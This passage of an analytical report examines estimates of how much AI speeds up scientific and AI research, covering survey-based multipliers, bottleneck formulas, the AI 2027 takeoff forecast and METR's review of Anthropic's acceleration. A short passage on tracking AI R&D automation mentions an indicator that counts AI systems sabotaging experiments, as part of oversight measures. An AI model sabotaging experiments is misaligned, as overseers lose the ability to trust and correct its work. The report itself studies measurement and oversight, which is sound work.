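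### From survey answers to hours saved

To estimate how much work AI could take over, Anthropic first ranked research tasks by how well AI can do them. A language model compared the tasks in pairs and judged which AI could handle more easily, producing a ranking much like chess ratings. The survey graded AI's involvement on a five-level scale from no use to full automation, and Anthropic treated these levels as AI taking over 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the human hours. It then matched the levels to the ranked tasks. According to 新智元, AI could take over between 27% and 52% of the hours in a new research project, with a median of 38%.

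No one timed any of this work. The usage data support the ranking to some extent, because the fifth of tasks that AI handles best drew two to four times as many sessions as their share of research time would suggest, while researchers hardly used Claude for the bottom fifth. But a correct ranking doesn't show how many hours AI saves on each task. If each grade saves a fifth less than its label, the median falls from 38% to about 30%. The estimate also applies the answers of biologists and doctors who like AI to statisticians and historians. In METR's trial, experienced developers could be wrong even about whether AI was saving them time.

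The ranking also correlates at 0.78 with how suitable each task is for reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model practises a task and receives a score. That makes sense, because AI companies can train a model most easily on work that a computer can check. But the correlation doesn't independently confirm the ranking, because SciNet's developers used language models to build the catalogue that rates this suitability. The two scores may agree partly because the models that produced them rate tasks similarly.

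新智元 converts the median of 38% into nearly two days of a five-day week and promises scientists a three-day week in its headline. This is probably a mistake, because SciNet classifies 63.4% of researchers' time as teaching, reviewing and other non-research work. If AI does 38% of the remaining 36.6%, it saves 14% of the week, or about 0.7 of a day.

### The bottleneck formula

A simple formula connects hours saved with output. Suppose a project takes T hours and AI removes a share s of them. The project now takes T(1 − s) hours. In H hours of work, a researcher who used to finish H/T projects can finish H/(T(1 − s)), so the output multiplier is

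M = 1/(1 − s).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the same reasoning to show how little extra processors help when part of a program has to run in sequence. If AI makes a share f of the work k times as fast without eliminating it, then s = f(1 − 1/k). However large k is, M cannot exceed 1/(1 − f).

The formula gives an upper limit because it treats AI as free and assumes that researchers spend all the time they save on further projects of the same kind. Anthropic does charge for the AI in its model. It assumes that a researcher costs $95 an hour and an AI agent $30, and that the agent needs 0.2 hours to replace one human hour. Replacing $95 of labour therefore costs $6. If c is the ratio 6/95, or about 0.063, the same budget buys

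M = 1/(1 − s + sc)

times as much research.

| Share of hours AI takes over | AI is free | AI costs $6 per hour replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| 38% | 1.61 | 1.55 |
| 52% | 2.08 | 1.95 |
| 75% | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 93.75% | 16 | 8.2 |
| 100% | No limit | 15.8 |

Anthropic's factors for today's AI are 2.02 in statistics, 1.96 in computer science, 1.41 in chemistry, 1.36 in anthropology and 1.35 in the arts. If the fields with the highest and lowest shares also have the highest and lowest factors, both factors lie between the values in the table's two columns. The present-day estimate is therefore little more than the bottleneck formula applied to the shares of 27% to 52%, and it is about as reliable as those shares.

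The table also shows that the multiplier grows faster at higher shares. When AI is free, raising the share from 38% to 52% adds about 0.5 to the multiplier, while raising it from 75% to 93.75% adds 12. A forecast of sixteenfold output therefore depends on almost no work remaining for people, and a small error in estimating what remains changes the forecast a great deal.

### Where the limit of sixteen comes from

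The factor of 16 is a ratio of two prices. An hour of a researcher's work costs $95 and the equivalent AI work costs $6, so the same budget buys 15.8 times as much work from AI. If AI does everything, that ratio is the multiplier, and halving the price of AI would double it. The multiplier measures research per dollar. "Output per researcher" no longer means much in this scenario, because the money for researchers is spent on AI instead.

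To keep the cost at $6 an hour, agents must rarely need a second attempt and researchers must spend little time checking their work. If every job needs two attempts, the cost rises to $12 an hour and the limit falls to 7.9. If a researcher instead spends six minutes checking each hour of AI work, that adds $9.50 and the limit falls to 6.1. The assumed $30 an hour may also be low for open-ended research. In the experiment with unguided agents, GPT-5.6 Sol spent $3,000 in just over two days, or roughly $60 an hour.

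People still check much of what AI produces. Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when a request needed more expertise. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Better models may need less supervision, but a sixteenfold gain is possible only if they need almost none.

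Anthropic has corrected an estimate for such problems before. In an earlier study of 100,000 conversations, it had Claude estimate the time saved per task. The estimate was 80%, but it left out the time people spent checking Claude's work outside the conversation. Anthropic also estimated that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to growth in US labour productivity. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that this figure fell to between 1.0 and 1.2 points once the company counted Claude's failures, and to between 0.6 and 0.8 once it also allowed for essential tasks that AI could not speed up.

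### Complementary tasks and the laboratory

In the laboratory fields of agriculture, biomedicine, chemistry and materials science, the reported factor of 3 to 4 is higher than the bottleneck formula allows if people still do the hands-on tasks. Those tasks take 38% to 41% of research hours. If 40% of the hours stay with people, the factor can be at most 2.5 with free AI, or 2.3 at Anthropic's price.

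The formula assumes that tasks are perfect complements, meaning that every result needs a fixed amount of each kind of work. The slowest step then limits the rate of output, and extra help elsewhere is wasted. A chemist who needs 40 hours at the bench for each result gains nothing from a second data analyst once the analysis keeps up with the experiments.

Real research is usually more flexible. If simulation and analysis become almost free, the chemist can simulate more compounds before choosing which to make, and can learn more from each measurement. Each result then needs more desk work and less bench work. Economists describe this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution σ, the quantity that measured how easily extra code could replace human effort in the model of software releases. If a share h of the original cost is hands-on work and AI does the rest at relative price c, a fixed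 budget yields

M = [h + (1 − h)c^(1−σ)]^(−1/(1−σ)).

When σ = 0, this reduces to the bottleneck formula. As σ approaches 1, M approaches (1/c)^(1−h). The table applies the formula to full automation of desk work at Anthropic's prices and adds a free-AI column for comparison.

| Elasticity σ | 40% hands-on | 40% hands-on, free AI | 4% hands-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 2.3 | 2.5 | 9.9 |
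| 0.5 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| 1 | 5.2 | No limit | 14.2 |

Values of σ between about 0.4 and 0.7 reproduce the reported factor of 3 to 4 for laboratory fields. This range is an inference from the published factors, but the model must include some substitution, because without it the factor for these fields could not exceed 2.5 at any price of AI.

With σ = 0.5, the factor of 3.3 depends on two changes. Researchers use 45% less hands-on work for each result, and the money saved on desk work pays for 1.8 times as many hours of hands-on work (1.8/0.55 = 3.3). Either change could fail to happen, since data analysts may not be good chemists and a laboratory may have no free benches or instruments. If the hours of hands-on work cannot increase, output can rise at most 2.5-fold at this elasticity, even with unlimited desk work.

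The last column of the table casts doubt on the estimates for desk-based fields. 新智元 says that hands-on work takes only about 4% of the hours in most fields, and lists statistics, computer science, economics, mathematics, psychology and the arts among those that would speed up 15- to 16-fold. But a 4% share would limit the speedup to 12.6-fold at σ = 0.5, and to about 14-fold even at σ = 1. A 15-fold speedup at σ = 0.5 would require hands-on work to take less than 1% of the hours. That is plausible for mathematics but less so for psychology, where many experiments need people to take part.

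Labour hours also leave out time spent waiting. Cells need days to grow, and patients in a trial may need years of follow-up. A laboratory can run several projects at once, so waiting need not reduce how many results it produces each year, but it does delay work that depends on an earlier result. The output of a laboratory-based field could therefore triple while its progress multiplier stayed well below three.

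### Why computer science reaches eight

In Anthropic's middle scenario, AI does 75% of non-physical work. 新智元 reports that this would multiply output by almost 8 in computer science, 7 in statistics, 6 in economics, and 2 to 3 in laboratory and medical fields. But at s = 0.75, the bottleneck formula limits the multiplier to 4 if AI is free, or 3.4 at Anthropic's price.

Substitution between tasks cannot explain the gap if AI replaces 75% of the hours in every desk task. The time researchers need then falls by the same proportion for all those tasks, so they gain nothing by shifting from one to another, and the factor stays at 3.4 for any σ. Fields with equally little hands-on work would also have the same factor, but their reported factors range from 6 to 8. Some tasks must therefore be more fully automated than others. The table shows results for several uneven distributions of automation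 and compares each with the laboratory result.

| What AI takes over | σ | Computer science | Laboratory fields, all desk work automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of the hours in every desk task | 0.5 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| 75% of desk tasks completely, none of the rest | 0.5 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| 75% of desk tasks completely, none of the rest | 1 | 7.9 | 5.2 |
| 75% of desk tasks completely, 60% of the hours in the rest | 0.5 | 8.0 | 3.3 |
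| Reported factors | | Almost 8 | 3 to 4 |

An elasticity of 1 fits computer science but gives 5.2 for laboratory fields, well above the reported range. The last version fits both. In it, AI completely automates three-quarters of the desk tasks and does 60% of the rest, so it takes over about 90% of the desk hours. The 60% was chosen to fit, and other combinations would fit as well. For example, 75% could be a minimum that many tasks exceed.

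The most likely explanation is therefore that "75%" understates how much work AI does in the computer science scenario. Increasing the share of hours from 75% to 90% raises the factor from 3.4 to 6.4, and substitution between tasks raises it from 6.4 to 8. Applying the bottleneck formula to the headline percentage gives at most half the reported gain.

The present-day estimate depends much less on σ. If AI takes over a quarter of the hours in some tasks, half in others and three-quarters in the rest, for an average of 52%, the factor is about 1.95 with no substitution and 2.06 at σ = 1. Nearly all the uncertainty in the present-day estimate is about how many hours AI saves. In the automation scenarios, a good deal is also about how flexibly scientists can reorganise their work.

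### Evidence from the bench

The automation scenarios leave hands-on work to people, but AI might still help them do it better. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial, published in February 2026, in which 153 novices attempted biology laboratory procedures with or without the help of language models from mid-2025. The groups did not differ significantly on the main outcome, completion of the whole workflow. A later analysis estimated that the group with AI succeeded at a typical task at about 1.4 times the rate of the group without it, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

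That interval is compatible with AI lowering novices' success rate, leaving it unchanged or more than doubling it. The 1.4 is also unrelated to Anthropic's 1.41 for chemistry, which mostly comes from faster desk work. Hong and colleagues measured whether people succeeded at the bench, and a higher success rate saves time only because people repeat fewer failed attempts.

Even so, the trial shows how much the laboratory estimate could change. Suppose that succeeding 1.4 times as often cuts the hands-on hours per result by the same factor. With σ = 0.5 and 40% hands-on work, the estimate under full automation of desk work then rises from 3.3 to 4.2. Replacing 1.4 with the ends of the trial's interval gives 2.6 and 6.3. Professional scientists would probably gain less than novices, because a chatbot has less to teach people who already know the procedures. The models have also improved since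 mid-2025, and no comparable trial has tested the newer ones.

Robots could remove the bottleneck more directly, as the A-Lab tries to do. Anthropic estimates in separate research that robots can already do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but that they compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of them. That share may be higher in chemistry labs, because the estimate covers the whole economy and a chemist's time costs more than most workers'. Still, the estimate suggests that AI could automate desk research well before robots become a cheap replacement for people doing lab work.

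### Data that could refute the present-day estimate

Anthropic's estimate for today's AI assumes full adoption, which makes it hard to refute with ordinary statistics. If a field's output barely rises, a defender can say that too few people use the tools properly. If only 20% of statisticians fully adopted AI and each doubled their output, the field's total would rise by 20%, which could look like a few years of normal growth. The flat publication counts described earlier therefore don't show whether the estimate is right.

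A trial can create the full adoption that the scenario assumes. One group of statisticians would receive training and unlimited access to AI, and would agree to use it on every suitable task, while another group would work without it. Suppose each group has 100 people, and in a year the group with AI finishes 260 projects and the group without it finishes 200. The ratio is 1.3, and if projects finish at random, the 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 1.6. If reviewers who didn't know which projects used AI found them equally good, that result would refute the factor of 2.02 for statistics. The trial would also have to count the cost of the AI, because Anthropic's factor describes output for a fixed budget.

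Anthropic's own randomized experiment with social scientists comes closest to this design. It can test the scenario if Anthropic also reports the effect on people who used Claude Code heavily.

Time records would give an answer sooner. Researchers could log their hours on matched projects with and without AI, including the time they spend writing instructions, checking results and repairing mistakes. If statisticians who used AI wherever they could saved 30% of their hours, and the upper end of the interval was 40%, the factor from the bottleneck formula would be at most 1.67. The estimate of 2.02 would then fail, unless the statisticians had also found better ways to divide their work between tasks.

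Comparing fields offers a further test. Anthropic's factors are 2.02 for statistics and 1.41 for chemistry, which implies that the factor for statisticians should be about 1.4 times the factor for chemists. If both turned out to be 1.7, the average would be right, but the method of predicting gains from task rankings would be wrong, and there would be little reason to trust it for the automation scenarios.

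No one can yet test the factors of 8 and 16, because nobody has automated that much research. But researchers can now measure some of the assumptions behind them, including the cost of replacing an hour of work and the elasticity σ. If σ is 0.5, chemists who make full use of today's AI should need about 16% less bench time for each confirmed result. If σ is 0, they should need as much as before, and the limit for laboratory fields would be about 2.3.

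## AI research: from faster staff to faster progress

AI companies do nearly all their research on computers, so hands-on work hardly slows them down. But researchers have to test their ideas by training and running models, and they have a limited supply of chips for those experiments. If AI makes the staff three times as productive while the number of chips stays the same, progress will speed up by a smaller factor. Forecasters disagree widely about how much smaller.

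### The progress multiplier of AI 2027

In April 2025, a group of forecasters published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass people. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives the numbers behind it. Its "AI R&D progress multiplier" is how much faster AI software improves with AI's help than without it. If a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without any AI newer than 2024, the multiplier is 5. It covers only algorithmic progress, which means getting more capability from the same computing power.

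The baseline company may still use AI in fixed roles, such as generating training data, but not to choose, design or carry out experiments. Its staff and chips follow the past growth trend of a hypothetical leading company. Without that rule, a real company could raise its multiplier by dismissing researchers it no longer needed, because its baseline would then have fewer people too. The rule is sensible, but it means that no company can observe its own baseline.

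Kokotajlo and Lifland attach multipliers to four milestones and assume that a company reaches the first in March 2027.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Multiplier | Years humans alone would need to reach the next milestone | Calendar time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best coder's work, 30 times as fast and in many copies | 5 | 4 (15% chance of 0) | 0.3 years |
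| Superhuman AI researcher | The best researcher's whole job, 30 times as fast and in many copies | 25 | 19 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Research far better than the best human's | 250 | 95 | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task far better than the best human | 2,000 | | |

To get from human years to calendar time, they let the multiplier rise exponentially from one milestone's value to the next. If people alone would need H years, and the multiplier climbs from a to b as the work gets done, the calendar time is

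T = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a).

For the second step, 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln 10 gives 0.30 years, which matches the published median from the simulation. The third step gives 0.16 years, which also matches. The first step gives 0.40 years, or about 0.34 after allowing for the 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

The three steps fit 118 years of human work into less than a year, mostly because the multiplier rises. If it stayed at 5, the same work would take nearly 24 years. The human-only estimates are also extremely uncertain, with 80% intervals of 2.3 to 380 years for the second step and 2.4 to a million years for the third. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch, whom Kokotajlo and Lifland consulted, expected the first step to take about 0.55 years and the second about one year.

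### How the authors chose 5 and 25

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make coding about a hundred times as fast. People would still choose the experiments and chips would still have to run them, so the gain in progress would come from using the chips better. The company could concentrate them on its best project (a factor of 1.5 to 3), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste less computing on bugs (1.2 to 2) and learn more from each run (1.1 to 1.5). Copies of one AI may share the same blind spots, which would reduce the gain (0.8 to 1). Together these factors give 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lower to 5 and call "just a guess".

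The same method gave 417 for the superhuman researcher. They rejected that as too high and used two other methods, which gave 26 and 24. The agreement between these results is weaker evidence because both methods include the same factor of 2.5 for raising every researcher to the level of the best. That factor comes from eight friends who work or have worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The method that gave 26 also relies on an informal poll of six AI safety researchers. Their median answer was that with a tenth of the computing power they would work at 60% of their present speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because research at the leading companies needs more computing power. With the original 60%, the method would have given about 50. So they sometimes chose the more cautious number, but whether the estimate was 25 or 50 still depended on their judgment.

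### Greenblatt's conversion

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, separates labour from progress more clearly in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (2024). By his definition, AI accelerates labour threefold if it is as useful to an AI company as having its employees run three times as fast. His baseline is the AI publicly available in January 2023.

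He assumes that software supplies two fifths of AI progress and that growth in computing supplies the other three fifths. If labour becomes L times as productive and the shortage of chips cancels a share b of the gain, total progress runs

3/5 + 2/5 × [1 + (L − 1)(1 − b)]

times as fast. When L is 3, software would progress 3 times as fast without a bottleneck, 2.5 times with a quarter of the gain lost and 2 times with half lost. Total progress then runs 1.8, 1.6 or 1.4 times as fast. Unlike the bottleneck formula for research tasks, this one has no upper limit, because it adds two sources of progress and one of them can keep growing.

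All the inputs are guesses. Greenblatt thinks the loss at L = 3 is probably around a quarter. For L = 10 he estimates total progress at 3.2 times the old pace, which implies a loss of about 39%. The loss is larger because he expects chips to become scarcer relative to labour as labour speeds up. Kokotajlo and Lifland put software's share at about half, which would raise total progress at L = 3 from 1.6 to 1.75 times the old pace. Their own multiplier for software already allows for the shortage of chips, so no further loss is deducted. Their factor of 5 for a superhuman coder would therefore make total progress 2.6 times as fast with Greenblatt's share, or 3 times with theirs.

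The formula also shows how much more productive labour must become for a claim about progress to hold. To double total progress, labour has to become 4.3 times as productive if a quarter of the gain is lost, or 6 times if half is. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute used a higher threshold in a pilot survey of forecasters, defining rapid acceleration as a more than threefold rise in the rate of AI progress. Labour would then have to become at least 7.7 times as productive if a quarter of the gain is lost, or 11 times if half is.

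A commenter on Greenblatt's post raised a problem with the definition. Companies train reasoning models partly on data that earlier models produce or grade. If this training were impossible without AI, a fairly weak model might already have been worth more than doubling every employee's speed. Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees would otherwise do, and conceded that this makes the definition less precise. This restriction also excludes an AI that is poor at employees' usual work but very good at mass-producing new training exercises.

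### Critics of the conversion

A common objection applies the bottleneck formula. If AI cannot speed up 10% of researchers' work, progress can run at most ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that AI could also choose better experiments. If it picked experiments that were five times as informative, progress could be five times as fast even if each one took as long as before. A strict limit based on working hours then no longer holds, but only if AI's judgement about what to try far exceeds people's. They infer that this is possible from the large differences they see between human researchers.

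A stronger objection is that AI research also needs chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who argue that reliance on experiments and data would keep any burst of software progress to less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar argument from Whitfill and Wu, that computing and thinking are complements in the largest-scale experiments. If so, extra researchers would be of little use without more chips.

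If labour and computing count equally in the formula for software releases and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 (both values are illustrative), even unlimited labour would only double the pace of software progress. The table compares this case with Greenblatt's and keeps his two-fifths share for software.

| How labour affects software progress | Total progress, labour × 3 | Total progress, labour × 10 |
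|---|---|---|
| No computing bottleneck | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Greenblatt's best guess | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Half the gain lost | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Square root of the labour gain | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Strong complements | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Greenblatt calls the square root a reasonable starting guess, though it gives much lower results than his main estimate. With three times the labour, all five versions give results between 1.2 and 1.8, which would be hard to tell apart in practice. With ten times the labour, the results range from a modest improvement to more than a quadrupling. Evidence from the first stage of automation may therefore do little to show which version holds later.

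### Four researchers and one very fast program

In late 2024, the AI 2027 forecasters asked four researchers at leading AI companies how much AI was speeding up algorithmic progress. The median answer was about 1.15 times the pace without any post-2022 AI. The forecasters later listed five responses, one from a former employee, that ranged from just over 1.05 to 2.

They doubt that respondents answered the question as intended. They concluded from other answers in the survey that at least two people had not understood the difference between faster labour and faster progress. If 1.15 describes labour, Greenblatt's formula with a quarter of the gain lost gives 1.045 for total progress. The scenario's website put the multiplier for December 2024 at only 1.05, partly because it used a later baseline and partly because the forecasters also relied on their own judgement. That may have been right,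 but a survey this small, which they then adjusted downwards, is only a weak test of their forecast.

Results on single tasks can be far larger. Anthropic reported in 2026 that a model had made training code run about 52 times faster on one task. That factor compares the speed of two versions of a program. It does not measure how much time an engineer saved, and it is even less informative about how fast the company's research advances.

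Suppose code of this kind uses 5% of a company's computing. Making it 52 times as fast would free 4.9% of the total, enough for about 5% more experiments. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because engineers have usually already optimised the code that a company depends on. The saving also comes only once, whereas a progress multiplier of 52 would require improvements to keep arriving 52 times as fast. Someone had also already chosen the task and defined success, and a superhuman coder would leave that part of research to people.

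### What companies could record

Chan and colleagues propose 14 indicators for tracking the automation of AI research. About half concern how well people can oversee it. For example, one counts incidents in which AI systems sabotage experiments. The table covers the indicators most directly related to speed.

| Indicator | Possible sign of automation | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share: computing as a percentage of research spending | It rises as agents replace salaried work | Larger training runs, dearer chips and waste also raise it |
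| Distribution of computing | More goes to the company's own agents, relative to customers' use | More efficient models need less computing for the same work |
| Researchers' time | People write less code and spend more time directing and checking AI | Priorities change, and software cannot record thinking away from the screen |
| Headcount | Fewer researchers | Demand for people can rise while they remain the bottleneck |
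| Staff surveys | Larger reported gains | People misjudge their gains and stop counting tasks that AI has taken over |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | AI alone does better than the other two | Test tasks are tidier than real research |
| Computing needed for a fixed score | It falls faster than before | The cause may be better data or larger scale |

One indicator is not enough. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on research staff and $4 billion on computing for research, a capital share of 80%. If it buys another $5 billion of computing for one huge training run, the share rises to 90% without any automation. If it instead replaces half its staff with agents that cost $0.1 billion to run, the share rises to 89%. Data on how the company uses its computing would distinguish the two cases, because the extra money goes to training in the first and to running agents in the second.

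Chan and colleagues think companies could report the capital share fairly easily from their existing accounts. Tracking researchers' time would take new software and raise privacy concerns, but it would show more directly what people have stopped doing.

Even a full set of these records might not reveal a sudden change. If AI did everything except set the direction of research, and people were slow at that, the indicators would show heavy automation while progress barely sped up. Automating that last task could then speed up progress enormously, with little change in most of the indicators. Chan and colleagues recognise this problem, and also point out that companies might understate automation if they fear government intervention.

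None of the indicators provides the missing baseline. The amount of computing needed to reach a fixed score comes closest to measuring software progress, and trials come closest to isolating AI's effect, so a company would need at least these two measures to estimate its multiplier.

### Later markers for coding

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, began to base its forecasts partly on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The group is forecasting when the Automated Coder will arrive, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

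Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2 now, that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The date depends heavily on the starting value:

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Source of the value | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | METR's follow-up trial, new developers | Spring 2030 |
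| 1.2 | METR's follow-up trial, returning developers | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | September 2027 |

Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound because METR's trial left out some people and tasks. The survey value is probably too high, since employees were judging their own speed.

The doubling time is less certain than the starting value. Estimates from Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain grew from 0.25 to 3, or 3.6 doublings. But the first figure is a median among 30 heavy users of Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Subtracting 1 also magnifies small errors in the early figure. If its true value had been 1.05, the gain would have doubled 5.9 times. The AI Futures Project first corrected its estimate of the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the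 newer model was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

Two other methods, based on revenue and on the length of tasks AI can complete, gave similar dates. The AI Futures Project finds this mildly encouraging but admits that its members may have unconsciously picked parameters that confirmed their views. A reader raised the more basic objection that a large speed-up for human coders does not show that AI can work without them. An agent that makes engineers 20 times as fast might still produce nothing useful if nobody corrected it.

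### Grading the scenario

By early 2026, the forecasters could compare the scenario with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measured quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. The August update, which dropped some older predictions and added newer data, put the pace at 70% to 90%.

AI's effect on software research lagged much further behind, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of its starting point. They made their original estimate before METR published its developer trial. The AI Futures Project later said that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. One of the graders, replying to a critic on the blog Second Thoughts, attributed this measure's very low score of 17% mostly to the same revision.

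Suppose, for example, the forecast was for uplift to rise from 1.13 to 1.50, and the latest estimate is 1.20. That is a rise of 0.07, or 19% of the predicted 0.37. If uplift actually started at 1.05, it has risen by 0.15, or 41% of the predicted gain. The second percentage is the fairer measure of pace, but both depend on unchecked estimates of uplift, including the latest one.

The AI Futures Project calculates that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continues at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%. Averaging the pace of many quantities hides the pace of AI's contribution to research, which matters most here because the forecast's later steps depend on that contribution growing. It can fall behind the forecast even while revenue keeps up.

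### Readings that would count against the forecast

The scenario puts the first superhuman coder in March 2027, though not all of its authors expected one so soon, and Lifland's median at the time was 2030. If no such system exists by April 2027, that date will have been wrong, but the multipliers of 5 to 2,000 will remain untested because they apply only once the system exists. The later forecasts are also conditional on companies going as fast as is technically possible, so a delay caused by a long pause in training would not count against them.

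The last milestone is almost impossible to refute. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100, even if a superhuman coder arrives on time. The earlier steps are easier to test:

| Date | Central forecast | Reading that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | Coding uplift of about 5, on Kokotajlo's August 2026 estimates | A trial inside a leading AI company whose whole interval lies below 3 |
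| May 2028 | Automated Coder, on the same estimates | Companies still cannot do without their engineers, and measured uplift is well below 20 |
| One year after a superhuman coder | Superhuman AI researcher already exists | People still choose experiments clearly better than AI does |
| The same year | Software progress 5 times as fast as with humans alone | An estimate whose whole interval lies below 3.4 |

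If the uplift really was 2 in August 2026, an uplift of 3 in June 2027 would mean that the gain had taken ten months to double instead of five. An Automated Coder would then arrive around the start of 2030. The third row allows a year because Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 90% chance that this step would take less than 0.95 years. The 3.4 in the last row is the lower end of the range they calculated for a superhuman coder. They say this range understates their real uncertainty, so a reading slightly below 3.4 would be only mild evidence against their forecast.

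Software progress, which the last row needs to measure, could be measured by the computing required to reach a fixed score. Suppose that people alone would cut this requirement to a third each year. A multiplier of 5 would produce five years of that progress in one year, cutting the requirement to 1/243, while a multiplier of 3.4 would cut it to about 1/42. If a company had a superhuman coder for a year and the requirement fell only to a ninth, the multiplier would be 2. Defenders of a higher multiplier could still argue that people alone would have slowed down that year, so the company should publish its estimate of the human-only rate before the year begins.

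## Anthropic: the finding that progress doubled

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to its internal records so that outsiders could estimate how much faster the company's models were improving than before. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR based its estimate on real scores, company records and interviews, whereas the multipliers in AI 2027 were forecasts about systems that did not yet exist. Anthropic has kept much of METR's evidence from the public.

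### A threshold for "dramatic acceleration"

The finding matters for Anthropic's rules as well as for forecasts. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safety measures to what its models can do, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. "Dramatic" is vague, and in 2026 the company tested its models against a factor of two. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast as it would be without AI. It had become less confident in that judgement because its most concrete tests were beginning to saturate, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for further improvement to show.

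Anthropic had earlier relied heavily on a survey of its staff to argue, in its February 2026 risk report, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found that the evidence did not adequately support it. The survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and its framing made the answers hard to interpret. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's more basic criticism was that the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up AI research a great deal before automating it fully.

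METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own evaluations suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so since its release. But readers could not have reached that conclusion from the risk report alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company's argument relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

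### Two slopes and their ratio

The system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models contain a more direct test. It uses a capability index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one score. This single scale lets researchers compare a 2024 model with a 2026 model, even if the tasks that challenge the newer model are far too hard for the older one. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI, includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

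The analyst plots the company's best score against time, chooses a break date t₀, and fits a line that may change slope on that date:

S(t) = a + b₁t + (b₂ − b₁) × max(0, t − t₀).

The score S rises by b₁ points a year before the break and b₂ points a year after it. The acceleration is the ratio R = b₂/b₁. If R is 2, the company now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. R doesn't show what caused the change, so the analyst also has to check whether something other than AI, such as faster growth in computing power, could explain it.

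Anthropic published ratios of this kind in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that scored well above the previous trend. The ratios depended heavily on the break date.

| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

Moving the break about ten weeks later raised the ratio from 1.9 to 4.3, because the second slope then depended almost entirely on Mythos. If a slope is based on two models released two months apart, an error of 2 points in one score changes it by 12 points a year, which is most of the slope before the break. The 4.3 was therefore almost worthless as an estimate of lasting growth, and even the 1.9 covered less than half a year.

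The next model, Opus 4.7, scored about 1 point above the old trend, whereas Mythos had scored 5.8 points above it. This didn't lower the ratio, because the test counts only models that set a new record for the company, and Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos. That rule makes sense for measuring the best a company can do, but it means that only the passage of time without a new record, and never an ordinary release, can count as evidence against an acceleration.

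An analyst who tries several break dates and reports the steepest result will find accelerations that are not there. Epoch AI reduces this problem by using a statistical criterion that selects a line with one break over a straight line only if the break improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. Epoch also fits curves that accelerate smoothly. If one of those fits best, there is no correct break date, and R depends on how much time the analyst includes on each side of the chosen date.

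### Eleven weeks inside the company

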